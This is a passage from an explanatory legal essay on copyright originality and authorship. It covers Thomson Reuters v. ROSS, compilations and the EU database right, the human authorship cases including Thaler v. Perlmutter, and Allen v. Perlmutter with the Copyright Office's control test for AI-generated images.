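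Before trial, Bibas had asked the Third Circuit to decide fair use and whether the headnotes and the Key Number System, Westlaw's numbered outline of legal topics, are original as a matter of law. On September 29, 2026, the court ruled for Thomson Reuters on the headnotes and on fair use. It found the "creative spark" in the editors' decisions about which issue each headnote would cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to describe the point concisely, as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports. This is a better argument than the marble analogy, since it relies on choices that a reader can find in the words. It is also consistent with the Canadian Supreme Court's view of headnotes.

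Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong. The objection is serious for headnotes like the one about *Feist*, but weaker for headnotes whose wording clearly departs from the opinion. According to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court After Appeals Court Refuses* (2026), the court refused on December 2 to rehear the case, and Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take it.

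The Third Circuit did not decide whether the Key Number System is original, because Ross had not argued the point in its briefs. That leaves part of the trial ruling untested. Ross had said that a "rote computer program" made most of the organizing decisions. Bibas answered that this was not decisive, because there are many logical ways to organize legal topics and Thomson Reuters had chosen one. But if a program made the choice, the existence of alternatives shows only that there was room for creativity, not that a person supplied any.

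### What a rival may take from a list of 50 restaurants

Thin protection is easiest to see with a simple list. Suppose a critic eats at all 500 restaurants in a city and publishes an alphabetical list of the 50 she recommends, with their addresses. There are about 10<sup>69</sup> ways to choose 50 restaurants from 500, and her taste determined which 50 she chose. Her selection is therefore original, though her alphabetical order is not. If she had simply listed the 50 restaurants with the highest official hygiene scores, the scores would have determined the selection, and she would probably have no copyright in the list.

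| What a rival does | Likely result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Copies her 50 addresses into a guide to all 500 restaurants | Allowed | Addresses are facts, and her selection has disappeared |
| Visits the restaurants and independently picks 50, including 30 of hers | Allowed | The rival did not copy |
| Takes 15 of her names and adds 35 others | Probably allowed | Most of her selection is gone |
| Reprints all 50, sorted by price | Probably infringes | Her selection is intact |
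| Reprints 48 and replaces two | Probably infringes | Her selection is nearly intact |

There is no formula for how many names the rival must change to avoid infringement. Bibas described a sliding scale in which the less protectable expression a work has, the closer a copy must be to infringe. The Ninth Circuit goes further and requires a "virtually identical" copy when protection is thin. In 2003 it applied that test to a photographer's product shots of a blue Skyy vodka bottle. The court had earlier held that the shots were original, but it found that later photographs with different lighting and angles did not infringe, because there are only so many ways to photograph a bottle for an advertisement.

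The critic also has to prove copying. Two critics who each picked 50 restaurants at random would share five on average, and critics with similar tastes would share many more, so a large overlap does not prove copying. Including an invented restaurant in her list, as Rural did with fictitious subscribers, would help. She would still have to show that the rival took her selection, which BellSouth failed to do despite the shared mistakes.

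If the critic also wrote a paragraph about each restaurant, those paragraphs would have ordinary copyright as text. A rival could lawfully copy all the addresses but not the reviews.

### The European database right

American law gives the critic nothing for the cost of her 500 meals. The EU sometimes protects such spending through the database right it created in 1996. A database qualifies if its maker invested substantial money, time or labor in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents, and nobody has to show creativity. The maker can then stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of the database, including by repeatedly taking small parts.

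The fifteen-year term runs from the start of the year after the maker completes the database. A database finished in June 2026 would be protected until the end of 2041. Publication within that period starts a new fifteen-year term. A substantial new investment in changing the database does too, so a publisher who keeps updating one may hold rights in the current version indefinitely.

The CJEU sharply limited the database right in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004). The Board ran British racing and spent about £4 million a year on a database of horses, jockeys and races. William Hill, a bookmaker, displayed the runners, times and courses on its betting website. The court held that investment counts only if it goes into finding or checking existing material, not into creating new material. The Board's work in drawing up the official list of runners for each race counted as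 creating material, so William Hill won.

The distinction can produce odd results. A company that records the address of every restaurant in a city is collecting existing facts, whereas the critic created her verdicts, so much of her spending might not count, even though forming them was the expensive part. The rule has a purpose, because an organization that creates data as a by-product of its main business is usually the only possible source. Without the limit, the Board could have controlled basic information about its own races. Rural was in a similar position because it assigned its subscribers' telephone numbers.

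Later law has narrowed the right further. In a 2021 case about a search engine for job advertisements, the CJEU held that the maker must also show a risk to its chance of recovering its investment. The right no longer covers data from connected products such as cars and appliances, which the EU's Data Act excludes. There is little evidence that the right has encouraged anyone to build databases. The European Commission's own 2005 evaluation found 3,095 European databases in a leading industry directory for 2004, compared with 3,092 in 1998. It is unclear from these figures what would have happened without the right, but they aren't evidence of a large benefit. The US Congress considered similar bills in the late 1990s and passed none.

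The database right belongs to whoever took the initiative and the financial risk, often a company, if they have the required link to the EU. The right doesn't depend on whether a person chose or arranged anything. If a firm paid for software to find and check thousands of existing restaurant addresses, it could qualify because of that spending, even if it had no copyright in the resulting list.

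## Why the author must be human

Telstra, Australia's largest telephone company, won a copyright case over its phone books in 2002 because of the labor that had gone into them, but lost another in 2010 mainly because software had compiled them.

The first case, *Desktop Marketing v. Telstra*, concerned a company that sold Telstra's directory listings on CD-ROM. On appeal, the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia found the directories original because Telstra had spent so much labor and money compiling and presenting the listings. Australia thus kept the labor standard that the US Supreme Court had rejected in *Feist*.

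Telstra later sued another publisher over its white and yellow pages for 11 regions. Before the trial judge ruled, Australia's High Court undermined the labor standard in a 2009 dispute about television schedules. Three of its judges wrote that copyright does not "reward work distinct from the production of a particular form of expression". The trial judge ruled against Telstra, and iTnews' *Telstra loses phone book appeal* (2010) quotes her as saying that "substantial labour and expense is not alone sufficient to establish originality".

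Keane (2010), in *Telstra Corporation Limited v Phone Directories Company Pty Ltd*, dismissed Telstra's appeal, holding that its staff had not compiled the phone directories because none of them had any conception of the books' final form. Many people had sold advertisements, typed in changes and corrected errors, and Telstra filed 91 affidavits describing the process. But a computer system called Genesis, or an older system before it, carried over the previous year's listings, extracted the entries for each region, applied the house rules and sorted the result. To make the 2009 white pages for Port Macquarie, an employee, Stewart Cooper, filled in a few fields in a program, such as the directory's code and the date, and the software built the file overnight.

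Justice Perram agreed in a separate opinion. He thought the person who controls a program will ordinarily be the author of what it produces, as a novelist is when using a word processor. But he compared a program running without that control to a plane flying itself on autopilot, and he did not consider Cooper the author because Cooper had decided little more than the year and the place.

Perram had no doubt that the directories would have been original if people had compiled the same file by hand. This is one judge's view, since Keane did not decide how much effort originality would have required, but it shows how authorship differs from creativity. Even if the two directories were identical, only the handmade one would have an author. An American court would refuse copyright in both for lack of creativity, as the US Supreme Court did with Rural's white pages, which people had compiled.

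Telstra also could not name everyone who had worked on its books. The appeal judges did not think it had to, as long as it could show that human authors existed.

### Spirits, wildflowers and a monkey

One of the best-known American cases on non-human authors before the current AI disputes is *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997). Both sides believed that celestial beings had composed a religious text, *The Urantia Book*, and delivered it through a patient of a Chicago psychiatrist. The foundation that published the book sued Kristen Maaherra for distributing it on computer disks, and she replied that a book without a human author has no copyright. The Ninth Circuit agreed that copyright law was not meant to protect the creations of divine beings, but it still ruled for the foundation. A group of followers had put questions to the beings and selected and arranged the answers, and the court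 found enough human creativity in that work.

In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the Seventh Circuit held that a living garden could not be copyrighted. Chapman Kelley, a painter, planted two huge ovals of wildflowers in a Chicago park in 1984. Twenty years later, the park district cut the garden to less than half its size, and he sued under a law that protects some artworks from mutilation, but only if they qualify for copyright. The court ruled against him on two grounds, neither of which was a lack of creativity. Most of what visitors see in a garden, such as the plants' colors and shapes, comes from nature and not from the gardener's mind, and a living garden changes too much to count as fixed. A design can therefore be creative enough for copyright and still lack the right kind of author.

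In 2011 a macaque in Indonesia took several pictures of itself with wildlife photographer David Slater's camera. Slater published them, and the animal rights organization PETA sued him on behalf of the monkey, which it called Naruto. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case because Congress had not authorized animals to sue under the Copyright Act. The judges noted that the Act mentions an author's children and widow, which implies that the author is human. They did not decide whether Slater himself had a copyright in the pictures.

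These rulings are consistent, but only the Seventh Circuit said outright that authors must be human, and it had a second reason for its decision. The Copyright Office's written rule is clearer. Its manual, quoted in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), excludes "works produced by nature, animals, or plants" and works that a machine produces automatically or at random without any creative input from a person.

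### The Register's question in 1965

In a report on the year's examining work, the U.S. Copyright Office (1965) warned that computers were raising difficult problems of authorship. It had already received applications for a piece of music, an abstract drawing and several compilations that were at least partly the work of computers.

Abraham Kaminstein, the Register of Copyrights and head of the Copyright Office, took up the problem in the annual report for fiscal 1965. He wrote that the "crucial question" was whether a person had essentially created the work, using the computer only as "an assisting instrument", or whether a machine had conceived and executed the expression. He did not ask how good or creative the music or drawing was.

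In 1973 the agency wrote into its manual that a work must owe its origin to a human agent. The next year Congress set up a commission, CONTU, to study copyright and new technology. CONTU concluded in 1978 that a computer contributes no authorship because, like a camera or a typewriter, it does only what a person directs it to do.

That description fits generative AI badly. The law professor Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, writes that the comparison with a typewriter "now rings hollow", since the same prompt can produce quite different results. But this doesn't support treating the machine as an author. CONTU could credit everything to the user because it thought the computer added nothing. If a system adds a great deal, the user has less to claim, but showing that anyone else should own the rest takes a further argument.

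### Thaler's application

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler made that further argument. He had built an AI system he called the Creativity Machine, which produced a picture of railroad tracks running through overgrown greenery. In May 2019, he applied to register the picture as *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* (*Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Millett, 2025). He listed the Creativity Machine as the author and himself as the owner, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine".

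The Copyright Office refused because no human had created the work. Thaler twice asked it to reconsider, each time agreeing that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" but arguing that the law should not require it. Thaler had also tried to have an AI system recognized as an inventor under patent law, so he probably worded the application to force a ruling on machine authorship.

Because of the concession, the courts never examined what Thaler had actually done to get the picture. When he sued, he told the trial court for the first time that he had given the system instructions and directed it. The judge would not let him change his account, because the new one contradicted everything he had told the agency. She ruled in 2023 that copyright had never covered works made without "any guiding human hand".

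### What the D.C. Circuit decided

Thaler appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Its three judges ruled against him unanimously in March 2025. Congress has never defined "author", so Millett, who wrote the opinion, looked at how the word works in the rest of the Copyright Act:

- An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, and a machine cannot own property.
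- The length of a copyright usually depends on when the author dies, and a machine has no lifespan in that sense.
- When an author dies, certain rights pass to a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren.
- An owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document.
- Unpublished works get protection whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and a machine has neither.
- Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions, and machines do not intend anything.
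- Where Congress mentions machines, it treats them as tools, which have owners who maintain and repair them.

Several of these points are weak on their own, and Millett admitted that none states a condition every author must meet. Many authors have no children, and in the nineteenth century married women could be authors even though the law stopped them from owning their copyrights, so her first point has not always held. She argued that the provisions together make sense only if authors are people. Thaler offered a dictionary definition of an author as "one that originates or creates something", but Millett answered that if "author" could mean a machine, Congress would have written rules about a machine's widow.

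Millett's second argument was historical. The Copyright Office had adopted its human authorship rule by 1973, and Congress kept the word "author" when it rewrote the Act in 1976, so it presumably accepted the agency's reading. CONTU's report is weaker support because it came two years after the Act. It also treated computers as "inert" instruments, so Congress in 1976 probably had no view about a machine that fills in the expression itself. The lack of a view is still a poor reason for a court to invent one, and Millett thought that any change should come from Congress.

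### What the ruling left open

The D.C. Circuit decided only that a machine cannot be the author. Thaler had given up the argument that he was the author because he built and used the machine, so the court did not decide that question. It also did not say how much a person must contribute when an AI system does part of the work. Millett called disagreements over how much is enough "neither here nor there" in a case where the applicant had named a machine as sole author. She also declined to decide whether the Constitution requires a human author. If only the statute does, Congress could change the rule by amending the statute.

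Millett left open how the law might treat machines that do not yet exist. She mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and wrote that Congress and the Copyright Office would have time to deal with creative non-humans that respond to economic incentives.

She stressed that the rule still allows copyright in works people make with AI, as long as the author is the person who "created, operated, or used" the system. Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* concludes that the human authorship requirement will have little practical effect, because it only requires nominally treating such a person as the author. That may be true where nobody checks how a work was made. But the Copyright Office refused to register *Theatre D'Opera Spatial* even though Allen named himself as its author.

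In October 2025, Thaler asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether AI outputs can have copyright "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". Sauer and colleagues, representing the government, described the dispute more narrowly, as one about "an image for which no human author had been identified". Thaler's wording might have covered people who write prompts, while the government's covered little beyond his own concession. The Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, according to Artificial Inventor's *Thaler v Perlmutter*, a page from the project behind his cases. The refusal did not decide who was right. It left the D.C. Circuit's decision in place, but courts elsewhere, including the one in Colorado that has Allen's case, do not have to follow that decision.

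### Companies as authors

The best legal objection to this is that American law already accepts authors who are not human, since a company counts as the author of its employees' work. Such work is called a *work made for hire*, and some commissioned works can also qualify if the parties agree in writing. Thaler claimed the picture on this basis, with the Creativity Machine as his employee. *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and colleagues, 2025), filed by professors, researchers and attorneys who backed his petition, makes the general point that a company has no family either, yet it can hold copyrights and sue over them.

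Millett replied that Congress chose its words carefully. The statute says an employer "is considered the author", which would be odd if the employer already was the author. Congress also gave works made for hire a separate term, 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first. The word "considered" seems like weak support for a rule. Millett argued more persuasively that the statute protects only "original works of authorship", whoever ends up owning them, and that the work-made-for-hire rule transfers the copyright in something a person has already created, so there is nothing to transfer if nobody created the work.

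The example of companies counts against part of Millett's list, because a company has no spouse or lifespan but can own a copyright and even be called the author. But it doesn't show that a work can come into existence without a human creator. A novelty company, for example, owns the copyright in a cartoon because an employee drew it.

Keane drew the same distinction in Australia. An employer may own the copyright, but the work still has to originate with a person. Telstra had employees working under its direction at every stage, but it still lost because none of them had given the directories their form. Having a company behind the work was therefore not enough.

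Comparing an AI system to an employee also has difficulties. The Copyright Office pointed out that Thaler and the Creativity Machine had no contract. Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues say the comparison would make people answerable for what their systems produce, such as outputs that infringe someone else's copyright. But a court can hold a user liable for copying without declaring the user an author.

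### Three arguments for a human-only rule

None of this shows that a human-only rule is a good one. Elmahjub tests AI outputs against the three traditional justifications for copyright and concludes that none supports protecting what the system itself contributes. Here are the arguments in outline:

| Justification | What copyright is for | What is different about AI outputs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
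| Incentive | It encourages people to create and publish works that benefit the public | The system needs no encouragement, and its makers and users have other reasons to act | Copyright in the output would cost the public something and gain it little |
| Labor | It gives people what they deserve for their creative labor | The user's labor goes into steering the system, which settles the final expression | The user deserves at most the prompts and any separate edits |
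| Personality | It protects works as expressions of the author's self | The final form comes from statistical sampling, not from the user's will | The output has no personal bond for the law to protect |

Even if all three arguments work, they show only that the usual reasons for copyright are missing. To conclude that AI outputs should not be copyrighted, Elmahjub also needs the premise that works are free for everyone unless somebody justifies an exclusive right. That premise fits the US Constitution, which lets Congress grant exclusive rights to promote progress. People who think creators have a natural right to their work would reject the premise, but they would then have to rely on theories based on labor or personality, where the case for AI outputs is weakest. Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues concede that those two theories are "not as applicable to AI".

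The entries in the third column are less secure. They are easy to accept for *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, because Thaler agreed that nobody had shaped the picture. For someone who rewrites a prompt hundreds of times, they depend on Elmahjub's claim that the randomness in these systems breaks the causal link between what the user wants and what the system produces. Elmahjub compares the user to a client who commissions a painting by describing an idea and leaves the expressive choices to the artist. The comparison is fair for a short prompt but becomes less convincing as the user decides more of the picture.

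The personality argument also has a gap. Elmahjub correctly points out that an algorithm has no reputation or honor to protect, but this rules out only a claim made for the machine. A user who exhibits AI images under their own name does have a reputation, which an altered copy could damage. The stronger reply is that harm to someone's reputation doesn't make that person an author, since a collector or a gallery can also suffer when someone distorts a picture.

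The labor argument adds the least in the United States, where *Feist* made effort irrelevant to copyright. Elmahjub uses it mainly to show that even someone who believes in rewarding labor should protect only what the labor produced. On this view, a person who spends a week writing prompts and an hour repainting a face would get copyright in the repainted face, and perhaps in the text of the prompts.

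### The people who build and run the machines

The incentive argument matters most because American courts usually explain copyright as an incentive to create. Millett wrote that machines do not respond to economic incentives, so denying them authorship should not reduce the supply of original work. One objection is that the people who build, buy and run the machines do respond to incentives.

The central argument of Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues is that investors in AI may spend less or move to countries with friendlier rules if AI outputs have no copyright. Programming an AI system, assembling its training data and directing what it produces may take a great deal of money, and without copyright, competitors can copy the results for free.

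Part of the answer is that these people already have other protection. Copyright can cover the code people write for an AI system, and a company can keep its training data secret and charge for access. Elmahjub suspects that this is enough for developers. A survey that the professors themselves cite is consistent with this view. In it, 78 percent of respondents said their organizations used AI in at least one business function, at a time when the Copyright Office was already refusing to register purely AI-generated material. Businesses evidently found reasons to use AI without copyright in such material, though the survey doesn't show what they would have done if they had it.

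Software copyright and access fees do not protect everyone who invests in AI output. Suppose a firm spends $200,000 running an AI system to produce 5,000 illustrations for an encyclopedia, and a rival copies them all the next day. Copyright in the software does not stop the rival, and access fees don't either if the firm has to publish the pictures to sell them. The firm has a real complaint, and some projects like this may not happen without protection.

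Still, the complaint is about investment, and Telstra and Rural could make the same complaint about their phone directories. If lost investment justified copyright, it would justify copyright in those directories too. A legislature that wanted to protect such spending could create a separate right for it, as the EU did for databases. Elmahjub calls such rights new policy tools rather than interpretations of copyright, and would require their supporters to show that the market fails without them.

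A rule based on investment would also have to specify whose investment counts. Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues would give the rights to "end-users or owners" of AI systems, who are often different people. Thaler built and ran his own machine, so he was both user and owner. But Allen used Midjourney, whose maker spent far more on the system than he did.

The professors also mention a line of American cases in which a program's copyright might extend to its output if the program does the "lion's share" of the creative work and the user's part is minor. In *Rearden v. Walt Disney* (2018), the owner of software for capturing actors' faces made this argument against the studio. The judge rejected it because the actors and directors had contributed too much for the program to have done most of the creative work. Applied to AI images, the theory would give the copyright to the software's owner when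 the user had contributed least, so most people who write prompts would get nothing.

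## When a person who writes prompts is the author

Stephen Thaler lost because he had told the Copyright Office that no person shaped his picture. Jason Allen says that he did shape his, so his lawsuit raises the question Thaler gave up. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*, a law firm's commentary, expects *Allen v. Perlmutter* to address when someone who writes prompts is the author of the result. (Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, is the defendant in both cases.)

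### Allen's 624 prompts

Allen wanted a picture of women in Victorian dresses and space helmets performing opera in a grand theater with a large round window. *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial* (Allen, 2024) describes how he got it. Midjourney took about a minute to return each set of four images. He then spent five to fifteen minutes working out which of his words had made a difference, and reworded the prompt to stress whatever was missing. He estimates that the 624 rounds took about 114 hours, not counting time spent thinking about the wording.

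In the complaint, Allen compares himself to a film director whose cameraman keeps missing the shot, and notes that the record for takes of one scene with dialogue is 148, far fewer than his 624 prompts. The comparison may not help him much, since a director who needs that many takes has little control over the camera.

Allen retouched and enlarged three pictures and entered them all in a digital art category at the Colorado State Fair, where *Theatre D'Opera Spatial* won first prize, according to Mondaq's *It Is Striking, It Is Award-Winning, Is It Entitled to Copyright Protection?*

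The Copyright Office refused to register Allen's work in December 2022. The examiner wrote that Allen "did not paint, sketch, color, or otherwise fix any of the deposit". The agency refused twice more, in June and September 2023, after Allen asked it to reconsider, according to the law firm McBrayer. Allen says the agency indicated that it might register the text of his prompts as well as his Photoshop edits.

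Allen sued in September 2024. He says people now copy the picture freely. One of them, an Australian who put the whole image into his own artwork, wrote that "as the IP never vested in Jason, no theft has occurred".

In August 2025 Allen asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and in January 2026 the agency asked for one in its own favor. The judge is William J. Martinez, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. McBrayer expected a decision in the second or third quarter of 2026. Faegre Drinker described the case as still pending in late May.

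Allen kept his prompts secret, so nobody deciding the case can compare his last prompt with the picture. He told the U.S. Copyright Office that revealing them "could have the effect of explaining a magic trick", and listed only the kinds of things they covered, such as the subject, tone, colors, composition and era. The Office points out that he did not claim to have specified how many people the picture should show, the colors of particular dresses or where the light should fall. His complaint describes the scene in more detail, but a court reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only what the agency had in front of it. Someone who kept detailed prompts and disclosed them would have a better case under the same test.

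### "Less originality than a directory"

IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) quotes Allen's argument that nobody could call the picture "garden variety", because it "literally won a state art competition". He also accused the Copyright Office of finding that the picture "has less originality embodied in it than a directory". That finding would be odd, because a telephone directory, Rural's white pages, is the standard example of a work with too little creativity.

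The agency's lawyers denied that it had ever made such a finding, even about the unedited Midjourney image. They added that the agency does not consider artistic merit, so the prize was irrelevant.

The refusal letters support the agency on this point. The examiner's objection in 2022 was about who had made the image, not how creative it was. Allen's frustration is understandable, because he made hundreds of decisions, while a critic who picks 50 restaurants from 500 makes far fewer and can get copyright in her list. But the list contains all of the critic's decisions, so a rival who copies it copies them. Most of Allen's decisions were about the wording of prompts that nobody else has seen, and the dispute is over whether those decisions also determined what the picture looks like.

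### How the control test works

The agency's fullest statement of its position is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), which followed more than 10,000 public comments. When the agency released it, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) put the test in one sentence: an AI output can have copyright only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". The reasoning behind this *control test* has roughly four steps:

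1. Identify what the person contributed. For the image that came out of Midjourney, Allen contributed text prompts, some settings and his choice among the results.
2. Separate ideas from expression. "Renaissance style" and "soft light" are ideas, because countless different pictures fit them.
3. Ask who turned the ideas into particular shapes, colors or words. The person is the author if they settled those things and the machine merely carried them out.
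4. Ask whether the person settled enough. Any copyright covers only that part.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. The agency accepts that a very detailed prompt may contain expression, and that the text of a creative prompt may have its own copyright, but it denies that today's prompts control how the system turns that text into an output.

In the agency's view, rewriting a prompt does not strengthen a claim to authorship, because each new attempt only "re-rolls" the dice. The Authors Guild compared it to spinning a roulette wheel until a good number comes up. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports on a legal fight over who owns the cartoon character Tung Tung Sahur, if anyone does. The character took only seven prompts, fewer than Allen's picture, but the control test depends in both cases on what the prompts determined.

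Comparing prompting to rolling dice goes too far when the person learns from each result. Practice doesn't improve a dice roll, but Allen says he learned which words affected Midjourney's images, and his later prompts may well have produced images closer to what he wanted. Still, someone can get better at prompting and leave most of the picture to the system, just as a restaurant customer can learn to order better meals without cooking them.

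### What one prompt fixed in a picture of a cat

The agency used Google's Gemini to make its picture of a cat in a robe. The prompt also asked for glasses, a pipe, a Sunday newspaper and stormy weather, then listed technical terms such as "70mm" and "sharp focus".

| Feature | In the prompt? | In the picture? |
|---|---|---|
| A cat with glasses, smoking a pipe | Yes | Yes |
| A robe and a newspaper | Yes | Yes |
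| A setting of highly detailed wood | Yes | No |
| The cat's breed, coloring and size | No | Yes |
| Its pose and facial expression | No | Yes |
| A human hand holding the newspaper | No | Yes |

When the agency ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

This is good evidence about that prompt, but the prompt was not a hard test. Many of its words describe photographic style rather than what the cat is doing, and a user who cared about the breed could have named one. The agency also claims more broadly that any written description of a complex image leaves important things out. That is surely true, but it can't be enough to defeat a claim of authorship, because photographers don't decide every detail either, such as where each leaf goes in a picture of a forest.

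Allen's case file contains more examples of Midjourney departing from its prompts. Given a request for a happy white bunny with low ears, it produced several with high ears, one with a missing ear and at least one that looked unhappy. A user who asked for an elderly woman as a hologram inside a Star Trek spaceship got a younger woman in a generic science-fiction setting. According to Midjourney's own documentation, a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

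The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve differently shaped owls, so its three words can't have determined the shape of any of them. Fixing the seed removes most of this variation but doesn't give the person control over the shape, since a seed number such as 123 has nothing to do with owls. The agency accepts this distinction, writing that the degree of human control matters, not whether the outcome was predictable.

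### Clients, programmers and a map printer

Like Elmahjub, the agency compares a prompter to a client who commissions a painting. American courts have often had to choose between the person who ordered a work and the person who made it:

| Case | What the client did | Was the client an author? |
|---|---|---|
| *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989) | Told programmers what tasks the software should perform | No |
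| *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990) | Gave a designer a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the result | No |
| *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991) | Assembled maps and directed a printer in detail on how to combine them | Could be |

In *Andrien*, the printer adjusted the scales, relettered street names and marked diving sites, but did not change the substance of what the client had put together. The Third Circuit said that a person can be an author without physically making the copy, as long as whoever makes it does only "rote or mechanical transcription".

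These cases favor the agency. Allen's list of tones, styles and subjects seems closer to the thumbnail sketch than to the maps. It may be less specific than the sketch, because a floor plan shows where the rooms go.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that the first two cases each had someone else who could be the author. When the judges ruled against the builder, the designer had the copyright, so they were deciding who owned a protected work. A ruling against Allen leaves the Midjourney image with no copyright owner. A court might reasonably hesitate longer before doing that, but the lack of an owner isn't a reason to call someone an author who isn't one. Australian judges accepted the same result when they found that nobody had written Telstra's phone directories.

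The agency also says that a client can "oversee, direct, and understand" what a human artist does, unlike someone using AI. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works* objects that the agency does not clearly explain why an AI user with enough influence over the result can't oversee and direct it. The objection is fair, but the agency hardly needs this distinction, because its cases show that directing a human artist usually isn't enough to make the client an author either.

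### What the photographer controlled in *Sarony*

Allen's best precedent is *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court's first decision on photographs. Napoleon Sarony had photographed Oscar Wilde, and a lithography company sold copies. The company argued that a photograph is the product of a machine and has no author.

The Court disagreed because of what Sarony had done before the exposure. He had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume, draperies and accessories, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted. Allen argues that he made the same kinds of decisions through Midjourney. He also argues, citing scholarship, that Sarony's assistants helped stage the scene and operated the camera.

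The agency's lawyers agree that an author can use a machine and need not make the work by hand. But they deny that Allen's prompts shaped his image the way Sarony's arrangements shaped his photograph. When Sarony hung a curtain behind Wilde, that curtain appeared in the photograph, with the folds he had given it. Allen's prompting was more like asking a camera for "graceful drapery" and getting a curtain he had never seen.

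One item on the Court's list is more helpful to Allen. Sarony could only suggest an expression, which Wilde then produced. The Court still counted this in Sarony's favor, so influence through words can contribute to authorship. But the expression was a small part of a picture that Sarony otherwise arranged directly, and he could see Wilde's face before the photograph was taken.

A holiday snapshot would involve few of the choices on the Court's list, since most people don't arrange costumes or lighting. The Court left open whether ordinary photographs qualify, but later courts accepted framing and timing as enough. In a photograph of a bridge, where the photographer stands and when they press the button determine how large the bridge looks, what it hides and which people are in front of it. A prompt for "a bridge at sunset with some tourists" specifies none of these things.

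A photographer's copyright is also limited to what the photographer contributed. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), a photographer had taken a picture of a father carrying his daughter outside a church, and Sony recreated it with actors for a television film. The First Circuit held that copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes or the church under a blue sky, because the photographer had merely found them there. Allen cited the case to show that luck does not defeat copyright, but the case also limits what that copyright covers.

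An author does not need complete control over a work. The agency accepts that a nature photographer who leaves a camera running can own the copyright in the pictures without knowing when an animal will walk past. The photographer chose the place, angle and exposure, and those choices constrain every frame. Allen would have to show this kind of constraint.

### Can an author adopt an accident?

Allen also argues that artists may claim results they did not plan. He relies on *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), which concerned mezzotint engravings of public-domain paintings. The Second Circuit held that copyright protected the prints because the engravers had produced distinct versions of the paintings.

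The court added that the differences could have been accidental. A copyist's bad eyesight, or "a shock caused by a clap of thunder", might alter the picture, and the copyist "may adopt it as his and copyright it". The decision did not depend on this remark, which makes it *dictum*, so it doesn't bind other courts.

Even if Martinez followed it, the passage would only partly support Allen's claim. The thunder is an outside force, but it works through the engraver's hand and alters an engraving already in progress. The agency reads the passage to mean that a person's own expression is theirs whether or not they intended it. In Midjourney's output, by contrast, all or nearly all of the expression comes from random noise and the trained model, so there is very little of Allen's own work for the accident to alter. Allen's lawyers conceded something similar when they wrote that choosing a shell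 on a beach may not make a person its owner in the relevant sense.

Jackson Pollock's drip paintings are a harder comparison, because chance affects the whole canvas. The National Law Review argues that repeated prompting more or less resembles the way many artists work, since they too turn small random acts into parts of a picture. The agency replies that Pollock chose the colors, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and applied the paint with his own movements. Although he did not know exactly where each drop would land, he wasn't choosing among finished paintings. This reply is convincing for Pollock, but it would be less so for an artist who released paint from a machine and kept only the canvases they liked. The agency would presumably have to question that artist's copyright as well.

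The law professor Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo provide a theory to go with these examples in *Authors and Machines* (2019). They hold that an author both conceives a work and executes it. Other people or tools may do the executing, but the author has to control it in some way. If someone could become an author by approving a result afterward, without any part in its execution, they warn, copyright "would effectively vest adopters with rights in ideas".

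Another law professor, Daniel Gervais, made the same point to the agency with the example of someone who goes to a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset, with trees in the distance. Even if they find one that matches the idea perfectly, they are not its painter.

Choosing counts for compilers because their copyright covers the combination they choose. The restaurant critic who picked 50 restaurants from 500 has rights in her combination of names but not in any restaurant. Allen had more to choose from, since his 624 prompts gave him about 2,500 images, but he picked only one, so there is no combination for copyright to cover. His choice would matter only if it gave him rights in the image itself, and a gallery visitor doesn't get those rights by choosing an image.

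### How much control is enough, and who decides?

The biggest problem with the control test is that the agency doesn't say how many expressive elements a person must determine for them to be "sufficient". Under *Feist*, a slight amount of creativity is enough, and Allen argues that "at least some" of the picture reflects his creative decisions. If he had really decided even a modest arrangement of figures and light, that arrangement ought to qualify.

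The agency answers that his decisions stayed at the level of ideas, but the border between ideas and expression is not sharp. "Women in a theater" is clearly an idea, while a page describing where each woman stands, what she is wearing and how the light falls across the stage is expression, at least as text. Law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the agency that a person should count as the author when their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their own original conception. The agency doesn't reject that in principle, but it disagrees about what current systems do with the details.

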